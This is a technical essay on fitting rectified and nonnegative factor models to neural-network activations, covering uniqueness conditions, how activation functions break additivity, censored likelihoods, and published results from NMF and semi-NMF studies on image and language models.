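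Rectified factors that are rarely active are more asymmetric than common ones. Skewness, which is κⱼ divided by the cube of the factor's standard deviation, is 0 for a Gaussian, about 1.6 for a rectified Gaussian with m = 0, and about 60 for one that is active 0.1% of the time. The rare factors that would make a code sparse should therefore also make the right axes easier to identify, although estimating their statistics takes many tokens.

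Independence is a doubtful assumption for the parts that motivated NMF. As Donoho and Stodden note, a limb can only be in one position at a time, so the factors for its positions exclude each other. If a limb has four equally common positions, the factors for any two of them have a correlation of −1/3. Whitening produces uncorrelated outputs, so they can't all be the true factors.

Many features of text probably exclude each other too. For example, a token in a French passage is usually not also in a German one. Exclusion is less of a problem for the cone conditions, because they depend on which combinations of factors occur and not on whether the factors are independent. NMF recovered Swimmer's limbs despite the exclusions.

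### The limit on the number of factors

All these guarantees require at most as many factors as coordinates:

| Guarantee | Atoms | Factors | Limit on the number of factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF with scattered atoms and codes | Nonnegative | Sufficiently scattered | Rank of the data |
| Factors that occur alone | Either sign, linearly independent | Separable | Number of coordinates |
| Volume criterion | Either sign, linearly independent | Sufficiently scattered | Rank of the data |
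| Dorrell and colleagues' autoencoder | Either sign, linearly independent | Spread widely enough | Fewer than the number of coordinates |
| Plumbley's theorem | Either sign, linearly independent | Independent and well-grounded | Number of coordinates |
| Third-order statistics | Either sign, linearly independent | Independent and asymmetric | Number of coordinates |

The rank is the number of dimensions that the data span, so it can't exceed the number of coordinates. If the number of atoms equals the rank, the atoms of any two exact factorizations span the same space, and an invertible matrix converts one set into the other. The uniqueness proofs then only have to rule out matrices that do more than reorder and rescale the atoms.

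This reasoning fails when the number of atoms exceeds the rank. Laurberg and colleagues give a 4 × 4 matrix of rank 3 with two exact factorizations into four atoms. The atoms span three dimensions in one factorization and four in the other, so no invertible matrix connects them. None of the guarantees in the table apply to a dictionary of 32,000 atoms for the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B, but some could apply to a dictionary of a few hundred atoms.

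### From unique to meaningful

According to Fu and colleagues, unique factors help to interpret data that follow the model, because no other factors could have produced the data. Dorrell and colleagues explicitly assume that the data follow the model, since otherwise there would be no true factors to recover.

Laurberg and colleagues tested what happens when the condition fails. They added pictures of a man, a dog and the sun to make images with a unique factorization. Small random errors in the images changed the atoms only slightly. They then altered the images where the man and the dog overlap, so that the pixels there no longer equalled the sum of the pictures, as happens in a real photograph when one object hides another. Once this error was large enough, the atoms became the man without the overlap, the dog without the overlap, and the overlap. Features that interact inside a network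 could produce similar artefacts.

Even an exact and unique factorization can be uninformative. Suppose researchers apply NMF to the output of a ReLU layer and allow as many atoms as neurons. An exact factorization always exists in which each atom is a single neuron and the code is the activation vector itself. If the factorization is unique, this is the only one, so NMF returns the polysemantic neurons the researchers started with.

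Uniqueness also depends on the choice of texts. If every French text in the sample is a rental contract and every rental contract is in French, the features for French and legal language might always be active in the same proportion, and a single atom would describe both perfectly. Adding English contracts and French recipes would split that atom into two, even though the network's weights, and therefore how it computes with French and legal language, would be unchanged.

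## How activation functions break the model's assumptions

The uniqueness results assume that the data follow the model. How closely activation vectors follow it depends on where in the network researchers collect them. The activation function, the nonlinear function inside an MLP block, affects the signs of the values, the number of exact zeros, and whether the contributions of different features combine by addition.

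### Rectifying before or after the sum

The rectified factor model and a ReLU layer both replace negative numbers with zero, but at different points:

factor model: x = A max(0, r) + n

ReLU layer: x = max(0, Wh + b)

The layer computes ReLU(Wh + b), where h is the vector that enters the layer, W is a weight matrix and b is a vector of constants. It rectifies after summing, whereas the factor model rectifies each factor before adding up the results and then adds noise.

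Suppose French text raises a neuron's input by 2 and legal language lowers it by 3. The table's last column shows the additive model that best fits the neuron's four outputs, with loadings of 1.33 for French and −0.67 for legal language.

| Text | Sum before the ReLU | Neuron's reading | Closest additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French only | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Legal only | −3 | 0 | −0.67 |
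| Both | −1 | 0 | 0.67 |

With the true loadings, 2 and −3, the additive model predicts −1 for a French contract, but the neuron's activation is 0. Loadings of 2 and 0 match the texts with one feature, but they predict 2 for the contract. Matching all four activations requires another factor, such as "French but not legal". That factor reproduces the neuron perfectly, but it isn't one of the two original features. It also can never be active with the legal factor, so the two aren't independent.

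A neuron's output for two features together can also exceed the sum of its outputs for each alone. If the bias b is −1.5 and each feature pushes the neuron up by 1, the neuron outputs 0 for either feature alone and 0.5 for both together. A factor for the combination would be a fair description here, because the layer has computed something new.

The ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged, so the additive model can be exact while the features' contributions to a neuron sum to a positive number. The model should be least accurate for neurons that different features often push in opposite directions.

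### Exact zeros and the censored likelihood

ReLU outputs contain many exact zeros, but the factor model gives them zero probability. Although its factors can be exactly zero, the model then adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate. When the factors contribute nothing to a coordinate, the noise makes it negative half the time, and a ReLU never outputs negative values.

This also distorts the noise estimate. Suppose a neuron is zero on 90% of tokens and the model predicts those zeros perfectly, while its errors on the other tokens have a standard deviation of 1. The average squared error is 0.1, so the fitted noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A typical error on an active token is then about three fitted standard deviations from the prediction, so it looks like a rare event.

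One fix is to model the values before the ReLU, Wh + b, which researchers can read directly from the network. If h is roughly a weighted sum of atoms, then Wh + b is roughly the same weighted sum with each atom multiplied by W, plus the constant b. But this is nearly the same as modelling the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2 model, an MLP block expands 768 numbers to 3,072 (*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, 2026). Those 3,072 values can vary in only 768 independent directions, so they add no information to h. This fix also misses anything the ReLU computes, such as the combination of two features above.

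The other repair is to put the ReLU into the model:

x = max(0, As + n), with s = max(0, r)

Economists know this treatment of the observed values as a Tobit model, and statisticians call the likelihood censored. Write μᵢ for the sum that the factors contribute to neuron i, and τᵢ for the noise precision. The likelihood of a reading is then

density N(xᵢ; μᵢ, 1/τᵢ) if xᵢ > 0, and probability Φ(−μᵢ√τᵢ) if xᵢ = 0

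A reading of zero means only that the sum plus noise was not positive. The table gives the penalty for a zero reading, measured as negative log-likelihood, when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The Gaussian case omits the constant term.

| Sum predicted by the factors | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian noise | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 1.84 | 3.78 |

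The censored likelihood nearly removes the penalty for the legal text, where the sum is −3, so the true loadings of 2 and −3 now explain all four readings well.

Harva and Kabán's algorithm would need only one more step to fit this version, treating zᵢ, the value before the ReLU, as another unknown. When the reading xᵢ is positive, zᵢ equals xᵢ. When xᵢ is zero, the approximate posterior of zᵢ is a Gaussian with mean E[μᵢ] and precision E[τᵢ], restricted to values at or below zero. The other updates then use the average of zᵢ in place of xᵢ, and the noise update also uses the average of zᵢ². For example, if the reading is zero, the predicted sum is −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of zᵢ is −1.29.

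Mathematicians have studied a version without probabilities. In *Accelerated Algorithms for Nonlinear Matrix Decomposition with the ReLU function*, Seraghiti, Awari and colleagues (2023) approximate a sparse nonnegative matrix X by max(0, Θ), where Θ has low rank. *An extrapolated and provably convergent algorithm for nonlinear matrix decomposition* (2025) describes an alternative from Lawrence Saul, which adds a hidden matrix Z with max(0, Z) = X and minimises ‖Z − Θ‖². Z plays the same role as the pre-ReLU values in the censored model.

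Rectifying the output makes a model much more flexible, which isn't entirely good for interpretation. *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Nonlinear Matrix Decompositions* (2025) mentions Saul's result that three factors can exactly reproduce an identity matrix of any size. Imagine 1,000 neurons that each respond to a different one of 1,000 inputs. Place the inputs at equal intervals around a circle, with angles θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and let

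Θᵢⱼ = 1 − c(1 − cos(θᵢ − θⱼ))

This is 1 when i = j and, for large enough c, negative everywhere else, so applying the ReLU gives the identity matrix. Because cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) = cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ, three factors are enough: a constant, a cosine and a sine. An additive model would need 1,000 factors, but each could stand for one input, whereas the cosine and sine only give an input's position on an arbitrary circle. A sign constraint wouldn't exclude the three-factor solution, because adding 1 to the cosine and sine makes them nonnegative. A prior that favours zeros would penalise it, because the factors are almost never zero.

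### Signs in different parts of a network

GPT-2 uses the GELU function instead of the ReLU:

GELU(x) = xΦ(x)

GELU is close to x for large positive inputs and close to zero for very negative ones. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.17 at x = −0.75. Nonnegative loadings are therefore strictly wrong, but setting the negative values to zero changes each by at most 0.17.

Most newer models use gated units, which multiply two branches together. *Prox* (2026) gives the formula for SwiGLU, the most common kind. For a single neuron it is

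output = u · SiLU(g), where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + exp(−g))

Both u and g are weighted sums of the block's input. SiLU(g) never goes below about −0.28, but u can have either sign, so the output, SiLU(g) · u, can be much more negative. With u = −4 and g = 2, it is about −7. Shafran and colleagues chose semi-NMF over NMF because MLP activations often have both signs. The output is also almost never exactly zero, since u or SiLU(g) would have to be exactly zero.

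Gating also undermines the additive assumption. For large positive g, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the output is roughly the product ug. If two features have strengths s₁ and s₂ and contribute to both branches, the product is

(u₁s₁ + u₂s₂)(g₁s₁ + g₂s₂) = u₁g₁s₁² + u₂g₂s₂² + (u₁g₂ + u₂g₁)s₁s₂

The first two terms on the right fit an additive model, with the squared strengths as factors. The last term appears only when both features are present. A factor model would have to treat it as noise or use an extra atom for that pair.

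An additive model fits most naturally in the residual stream, because each block adds its output to the stream. An MLP block's output is itself a sum of fixed directions, one per neuron, weighted by the neurons' values. This doesn't prove that the concepts people care about add up in the same way, although Shafran and colleagues cite some earlier evidence that they do.

| Location | Signs | Exact zeros | Defensible loadings |
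|---|---|---|---|
| Before a ReLU | Both | Practically none | Signed |
| ReLU output | Nonnegative | Many | Nonnegative as an approximation; signed with a censored likelihood |
| GELU output | Slightly negative at most | Practically none | Nonnegative as an approximation |
| Gated output | Both | Practically none | Signed for the values, but neither kind captures the products |
| Residual stream | Both | Practically none | Signed |

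### Activation functions in current open models

Few current language models have ReLU outputs. Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that SwiGLU has replaced functions like GELU, and *Prox* lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares Solar Open with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that SiLU activation is the only component all five share. Gemma 3 1B uses GeGLU, which replaces SwiGLU's SiLU with GELU, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

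Some developers limit the size of the two branches. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports clamping the linear branch to between −10 and 10 and capping the gate at 10, which made training more stable. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, uses SwiGLU, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, but the model card *Kimi K3* lists a newer function called SiTU-GLU. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives its formula:

output = [4 tanh(g/4)/(1 + exp(−g))] · [25 tanh(u/25)]

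This resembles SwiGLU for moderate inputs but keeps the output between −100 and 100, so the output can still be strongly negative. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* says the model's main change is to the attention layers, so the activation function is probably the same.

NVIDIA's Nemotron models are an exception. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses squared ReLU, max(0, x)², in its expert layers, where only a few of the MLP blocks run for each token. Lightning, a newer model described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), started from Nano's weights, so it presumably uses the same function. Squared ReLU needs only one branch, and *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) notes that this leaves room for a wider layer with the same number of parameters.

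Squared ReLU outputs are nonnegative and include exact zeros. Squaring creates products of features, but taking the square root of each value recovers the ordinary ReLU output, and a censored likelihood then applies. For most other current models, the residual stream seems to fit a rectified factor model better than the neurons do.

### Neurons as a trivial solution

Like NMF, a rectified factor model can reproduce the output of a ReLU layer exactly by using the layer's own neurons as atoms:

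A = I, s = max(0, Wh + b), n = 0

If the values before the ReLU are roughly Gaussian across tokens, the factors have roughly the distribution the model assumes. The main assumption that fails is independence, because neurons often fire together.

The likelihood of a rectified factor model can strongly favour the neuron solution. The density of Gaussian noise at its centre is inversely proportional to its standard deviation. The neuron solution predicts every zero exactly, so the density at each zero rises without limit as the noise's standard deviation shrinks. The likelihood of a dictionary that leaves some error can't increase in this way.

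Harva and Kabán's prior on the noise limits the density at each zero, but the limit is very high. For a neuron with a million zeros, the standard deviation of the noise could fall to about 0.000014, which would make the density at each zero about 70,000 times what it is when the standard deviation is 1. The censored likelihood removes this artificial reward for shrinking the noise because it gives each zero a probability, which can't exceed 1.

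Using fewer factors than neurons also rules out the solution in which every neuron has its own factor, although individual atoms could still be neurons. Moving to the output of an MLP block doesn't necessarily help, because the trivial atoms there are the directions that the neurons add to the residual stream. In a gated model, each neuron needs two atoms, one for each sign of its activation. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so a dictionary of 32,000 atoms has room for all 28,672.

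Recovering the neurons themselves would be disappointing, but perhaps less so than early work on polysemantic neurons suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where short descriptions of neurons could predict their strong activations. This evidence doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, since a neuron can matter for one task and respond to unrelated things elsewhere.

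Other methods seem to produce the same solution. Transcoders are networks that imitate an MLP block using sparsely active features, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many of those features as "neurons in disguise". Anyone fitting a rectified factor model should therefore check how much of each atom lies along a single neuron's direction before treating it as a new feature.

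### Training a network to have rectified outputs

Researchers can also train a network so that its outputs follow a rectified distribution from the start. Kuang and colleagues did this with image networks, in a method called Rectified LpJEPA. Each training step works as follows:

1. Make two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours.
2. Pass both copies through the network, which ends in a ReLU and produces 2,048 numbers per copy.
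3. Penalise the squared distance between the two outputs.
4. Draw random vectors whose entries are independent and follow the target distribution. Project these vectors and the network's outputs onto 8,192 random directions, sort the values along each direction, and penalise the differences between the sorted lists.

Without the fourth step, the network could give the same output for every image. The random projections work because two distributions are identical if all their one-dimensional projections are.

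Kuang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the frozen network to sort ImageNet-100 images into 100 classes. They tested both the rectified output and the encoder, which is the main part of the network before the last few layers. The table shows some of their results and the expected share of nonzero values, calculated from the target distribution. Before rectification, each target has mean m and variance 1.

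| Target or method | Nonzero values, expected | Nonzero values, measured | Accuracy, rectified output | Accuracy, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified Gaussian, m = 1 | 84% | 87% | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| Rectified Gaussian, m = 0 | 50% | 73% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Rectified Laplace, m = 0 | 50% | 69% | 80.4% | 84.7% |
| Rectified Gaussian, m = −2.5 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 67.8% | 82.0% |
| Rectified Laplace, m = −3 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 71.9% | 82.7% |
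| Nonnegative contrastive learning | No target | 0.9% | 76.9% | 82.6% |
| Ordinary Gaussian, no final ReLU | 100% | 100% | 79.5% | 84.8% |

Moderate sparsity did not reduce accuracy. In a wider set of runs, accuracy fell slowly until about 95% of the values were zero and then dropped sharply. The networks matched the target only approximately, since those with m = 0 had 69–73% nonzero values instead of 50%.

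Sparse outputs also don't require a rectified target. Nonnegative contrastive learning trains the network to match copies of the same image and separate different images, with a ReLU on the output and no target distribution. At about 1% nonzero values, its output was 5 percentage points more accurate than the rectified Laplace network's. Each ImageNet-100 result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

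These numbers don't show that the individual coordinates are interpretable. A linear classifier uses the whole vector, and rotating all the outputs and the classifier's weights together would leave its predictions unchanged. Kuang and colleagues also found that the coordinates depended less on each other than in some competing methods, but independent coordinates can still be meaningless.

A network can give almost any quantity a rectified Gaussian distribution. Suppose it calculates a score that mixes "cat" and "laptop". It could set the lower half of the scores to zero and stretch the upper half into the shape of half a bell curve. The result would match the target with m = 0 perfectly and still mix two concepts. *DSReg* (2026) similarly argues that methods with no decoder, likelihood or similar link between the hidden variables and the data can recover the variables at best up to a rotation,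 which leaves them mixed. A rectified target does favour some axes, because most rotations would produce negative values, but training doesn't require those axes to match concepts.

Kuang and colleagues' visual examples also compare whole vectors. With a rectified Laplace target at m = −2, the images most similar to a photograph of a cat on a laptop were mostly of cats, while at m = −3 they were mostly of laptops. When they cropped the photograph to the cat, the sparser m = −3 network found cats. It could therefore still represent cats, but this doesn't show whether any single coordinate stands for them.

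*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that sparsity alone doesn't show whether coordinates have coherent meanings or predictable effects. To check this for Rectified LpJEPA, researchers would have to examine the images that activate each of the 2,048 coordinates and then change the coordinates one at a time. Fitting a rectified factor model to the outputs wouldn't help, because if training worked perfectly, the coordinates would already be independent rectified variables and the correct dictionary would be the neurons themselves.

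## What nonnegative factorization has found in real networks

Researchers have applied NMF to the ReLU outputs of image networks, which are never negative, and semi-NMF to the neuron activations of language models, which are often negative. Like the rectified factor model, both methods produce nonnegative codes, but they place no prior on them. These studies are the closest available test of whether such codes are interpretable in practice.

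### Object parts in image networks

The earliest example seems to be *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018). The convolutional layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, compute an activation vector for each position in a grid over the image. Collins et al. collected these vectors from the deepest convolutional layer for a small set of related images and factorized them together. An atom's weights across the grid form a heat map of where it is active in each image.

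With one factor, the heat map for a set of gymnastics photographs covered most of the gymnast's body. Two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth highlighted the beam.

Collins and colleagues scored the heat maps against parts outlined by hand. The score is the area the two share, divided by the area that either covers. For cows, three factors scored 41% on heads, 59% on necks and torsos, and 22% on legs. A method trained on labelled parts scored 42%, 61% and 31%. The gap was wider for horses' heads, where the factors scored 29% and the trained method scored 47%.

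Some factors had no matching label. On motorbikes, one factor covered the top of the wheels and another the bottom, which might be a real distinction in the network or an arbitrary split. The best number of factors was usually between three and five, far below the several hundred coordinates of a typical deep layer, so these results don't test large dictionaries. The scores were also clearly lower for another network, ResNet-101.

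In the same year, Olah and colleagues used NMF in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* to condense an image network's neurons into a few groups that a person could look through. *CRAFT* (2022) added recursion, which breaks a concept into finer ones. The paper tested how useful the method was to people in three scenarios, and two other experiments with people supported the claim that recursion makes concepts more meaningful.

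Other methods outperform NMF on some measures. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) compares it with PCA and K-means on three image classifiers. K-means, which assigns each input to one cluster, gives the sparsest codes, followed by NMF. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes NMF's concepts as particularly interpretable, even though PCA reconstructs the activations better.

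### Semi-NMF on language model neurons

Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the main experiments, they picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. Every token in these 200 sentences gives one activation vector, which contains the values of all the neurons in an MLP block.

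In the factorization X ≈ AS, an atom is a weighted group of neurons that tend to be active together. Multiplying the atom by the MLP block's second weight matrix gives the direction this group adds to the residual stream.

The fitting procedure alternates between two updates:

A ← XSᵀ(SSᵀ + λI)⁻¹

S ← S ∘ √(([AᵀX]₊ + [AᵀA]₋S) / ([AᵀX]₋ + [AᵀA]₊S))

The update for A is a regression of the activations on the codes, with a small λ to keep the calculation stable. In the update for S, [M]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix M, and [M]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. The multiplication ∘, division and square root work entry by entry.

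For a single atom a of length 1 and a data vector x with aᵀx = 4, the best weight is 4. Starting from s = 1, the first update multiplies the weight by √(4/1) = 2. The next two updates give 2.83 and 3.36, and later ones continue toward 4. If aᵀx = −4 instead, the numerator is zero, so the new weight is zero.

Exact zeros are harder to reach with many atoms. If another active atom points partly in the opposite direction, the numerator stays positive, and the weight can shrink towards zero without reaching it. The objective also doesn't reward zeros in the codes.

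At each training step, the method keeps only the 1% of entries in each atom with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. In a Llama 3.1 8B layer, each atom then has nonzero entries for about 143 of the 14,336 neurons. For GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons, the method keeps 5%, or about 154.

This cut limits how many neurons belong to a feature, whereas a sparse rectified prior would limit how many tokens activate it. These constraints can produce very different features. In Hoyer's experiments on photographs of faces, requiring sparse atoms produced parts of faces, while requiring sparse codes produced whole faces.

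### Detection and steering results

The detection score compares how strongly a feature responds to sentences that fit its description and to neutral ones, with 0 meaning no difference. With 100 atoms per layer, more than 75% of the features in Llama and Gemma scored above zero. That is a fairly low bar, since a direction unrelated to its description would pass about half the time. The averages for Llama give a better idea of the size of the effect:

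| Layer | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average detection score | 2.99 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 2.35 | 1.89 | 0.48 |
| Standard deviation | 1.55 | 1.39 | 0.94 | 1.68 | 1.72 | 0.62 |
| Equivalent ratio of responses | 20 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 10 | 6.6 | 1.6 |

Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer does well because its activations have passed through little attention and mix fewer concepts. Their example features range from one for the word "resonate" to one for the idea of establishing or implementing something.

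Semi-NMF features scored about as well as, or better than, features from large public SAEs trained on the outputs of MLP blocks. They also scored better than features from 100-feature SAEs trained for the comparison on the same 200 sentences.

Semi-NMF's advantage was clearer in steering, where it beat the SAEs in every tested layer and often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, which uses labelled examples. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation vector for 72 neutral sentences from the average for 72 sentences that express a concept. According to Shafran and colleagues, the result can include unrelated concepts that happen to appear in the sentences expressing the concept.

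Still, the steering scores were low in absolute terms. The combined score for concept and fluency can reach 2, but semi-NMF's average in Llama ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23. In later layers, the descriptions also came from the tokens that each direction makes more or less likely, so steering with a direction and then checking for those tokens is somewhat circular. This circularity applies to all the methods, so it affects the absolute scores more than the comparison.

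Sparser atoms helped with steering but not clearly with detection. Keeping 1% of the neurons gave better steering than keeping 5% or 10% in all five tested layers of Llama. For detection, keeping 10% had the highest average in four of six layers, but the differences were small compared with the spread between features.

### How fair the comparison was

The comparison between the public SAEs and semi-NMF was uneven. The SAEs have much larger dictionaries, and the comparison used 100 of their features chosen at random, so many could be obscure. The semi-NMF features came from very little text, made up of sentences written to express clear concepts. At about 20 tokens per sentence, 200 sentences give 4,000 activation vectors, or ten per atom for the largest dictionary, which has 400 atoms.

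The small SAEs were trained on the same small dataset, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them with different settings and found a good balance hard to reach, because weak regularization made the features active too often and strong regularization left many of them never active. Semi-NMF might work better on tiny datasets, which is useful but doesn't show that it finds better features when data are plentiful.

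Another concern is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the training sentences, described the features and graded the steered text. Shafran and colleagues compared its grades with human ones on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8. This is decent evidence that the grading is reliable, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on ordinary text.

Shafran and colleagues compared random starting values with two more structured choices and got similar scores. In layer 23 of Llama, for example, the steering averages were between 0.41 and 0.47. Runs with similar scores could still find dictionaries with different features, because nonnegative codes alone don't make the atoms unique when atoms can have negative entries.

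### Neurons for the days of the week

Shafran and colleagues also studied how features share neurons. They fitted semi-NMF to sentences about dates and times and found an atom for each day of the week. Some neurons belonged to all seven atoms and others to only one. They then gave GPT-2 Large the words "I think that", amplified one group of neurons at a time, and measured the change in the logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) of each day's name. Each column of the table shows the effect of amplifying the neurons found only in one day's atom, except the last column, which shows the effect of amplifying those shared by all seven.

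| Logit of | Mon only | Tue only | Wed only | Thu only | Fri only | Sat only | Sun only | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.0 | −3.3 | −2.7 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 5.8 |
| Tuesday | −0.8 | 0.5 | −3.2 | −1.0 | −2.8 | −0.7 | −1.7 | 5.7 |
| Wednesday | −1.0 | −2.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −2.7 | −0.1 | −1.6 | 5.4 |
| Thursday | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.7 | 4.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.0 | 5.8 |
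| Friday | −0.8 | −2.4 | −4.3 | −0.1 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 6.0 |
| Saturday | −1.1 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 5.4 |
| Sunday | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −0.5 | −2.6 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

The shared neurons raise every day's logit by about the same amount. Each day's own neurons raise that day's logit and lower the others, with two small exceptions. This is probably the best evidence that the method finds groups of neurons the network uses, because the pattern is specific and the factorization didn't use the output logits. The main gap is that the table covers only the names of days, so it's unclear how specific the shared neurons are to days of the week.

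The pattern also suggests that a concept might split into additive parts. "Tuesday", for example, could be a general weekday part plus a small correction. A factor model with more factors could represent these parts separately, but the factors would not be independent, because the weekday factor would be active whenever any of the seven day factors was.

Shafran and colleagues looked for such hierarchies more generally by applying semi-NMF to the dictionary itself, with fewer and fewer atoms. For instance, features for Saturday and Sunday merged into one for the weekend. In a larger test with 873 sentences, they checked whether a broad feature promotes the same tokens as the narrower ones below it. In Llama, 46% of the tokens that the narrow features promoted most were also among the broad feature's top 50, compared with 5% for randomly matched features. The figures for Gemma were 37% and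 0%.

They consider this strong evidence that the hierarchy comes from the network, not the method. But the method itself creates some overlap. The second factorization rebuilds each narrow atom as a sum of broad ones, so related atoms share neurons and should promote some of the same tokens, whereas randomly matched features have no such link.

### Larger runs and newer evidence

Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that semi-NMF can compete with SAEs in small evaluations, but systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited. Shafran and Geva co-wrote the survey, so this isn't an independent verdict. The survey also describes a 2021 study in which Yun and others applied a similar method, with nonnegative codes and signed atoms, to the hidden states of BERT, an older language model.

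In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on the vision model DINOv2-B/14, whose activation vectors have 768 coordinates. They used semi-NMF as a baseline for their own method, which splits each neuron into several subunits that add up exactly to the original. Most methods produced 6,144 features, eight times the number of coordinates.

| Method | Rank by AI judges, out of 12 | Coherence score | Simulation score | Variance explained | Classification accuracy |
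|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 9 | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100% | 84.3% |
| PCA, 192 directions | 5 | 33.0 | 14.5 | 84% | 81.8% |
| Semi-NMF | 1 | 51.2 | 25.7 | 57% | 78.3% |
| TopK SAE | 8 | 47.6 | 26.7 | 89% | 82.2% |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 3 | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 2 | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100% | 84.3% |

Three models that can view images served as judges of whether the images that most strongly activate a feature belong together. The coherence score measures this from the similarity of the images' internal representations. The simulation score measures how well a single concept, used as a feature's description, predicts that feature's activation across all the test images. The last column shows how well the model classifies images when the method's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

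The judges rated Semi-NMF's top images the most coherent. It came fifth on the coherence score and seventh on the simulation score, which also includes weaker activations. So its strongest activations seem quite coherent, while the rest are harder to explain.

Semi-NMF reconstructed the data poorly, explaining only 57% of the variance with 6,144 directions, while PCA explained 84% with 192. Nonnegative codes can't be the reason, because with that many atoms semi-NMF could reproduce every vector exactly by using one positive and one negative atom for each coordinate. The loss must come from other constraints, such as a sparsity penalty, or from incomplete optimisation. Poor reconstruction matters because features can look coherent partly by leaving out whatever is hard to explain.

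Bağcı and colleagues also list semi-NMF as unstable, meaning that repeated runs give different features. Yet all the standard deviations they report for semi-NMF are 0.00, while the other learned methods varied across the three samples of data, so the semi-NMF figures may come from a single run.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tried to erase 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One of their methods finds semi-NMF features for a concept and removes those directions from the MLP weights. They then tested the models with four-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

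| Method | Gemma, accuracy on the erased concept | Llama, accuracy on the erased concept |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 43.7% | 43.8% |
| CRISP, based on SAE features | 32.9% | 36.9% |
| RMU, no dictionary | 43.4% | 22.8% |
| Semi-NMF and edited embeddings | 37.7% | 29.1% |

Lower scores are better here, so semi-NMF alone removed less than CRISP, the SAE-based method. Semi-NMF's steering advantage didn't carry over, but CRISP also retrains the model, so the difference may not be due to the features.

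The last row adds the EMBER module, which edits token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the model takes context into account. EMBER's factorization has sparse codes, because each feature keeps only the 1% of tokens with the largest weights and sets the rest to exactly zero. On its own, EMBER reduced accuracy on the erased concepts to 49.4% in Gemma and 45.8% in Llama. Replacing the same tokens' embeddings with an average embedding left accuracy at 62.8% and 69.6%, so the features captured something specific about the concepts.

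Of these experiments, EMBER produces the codes most like those of a sparse rectified factor model, with exact zeros for nearly every token. But Suslik and colleagues select weights by absolute size and don't require them to be positive. Embeddings don't depend on context, so factorizing them may be easier than factorizing activations.

The idea that features are small groups of neurons also has some support. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* proposes that the directions transcoders learn are sparse combinations of neuron directions plus uninterpretable noise, though this is still a hypothesis. It adds a training penalty that pulls each feature towards a sparse combination, much as the 1% cut does to semi-NMF atoms.

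### What a rectified prior could add

A rectified factor model would learn a noise level for each neuron, which would keep a few noisy neurons from dominating the fit. Separate noise levels are easier to justify for neurons than for the dimensions of the residual stream.

A rectified factor model would also learn how often each factor is zero. Semi-NMF has no parameter for this, and EMBER fixes the share of zeros at 99% for every feature. A feature for Tuesday should be much rarer than one for English text, and a rectified prior can represent both frequencies. The model would also assign a probability to each zero.

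Choosing the number of features is another weak point of these methods. Collins and colleagues could compare their factors with labelled parts, but language models have no such labels. Shafran and colleagues tried 100, 200, 300 and 400 atoms. More atoms usually improved detection, but in layer 12 of Gemma they made it worse, possibly because there were more atoms than meaningful concepts in that layer.

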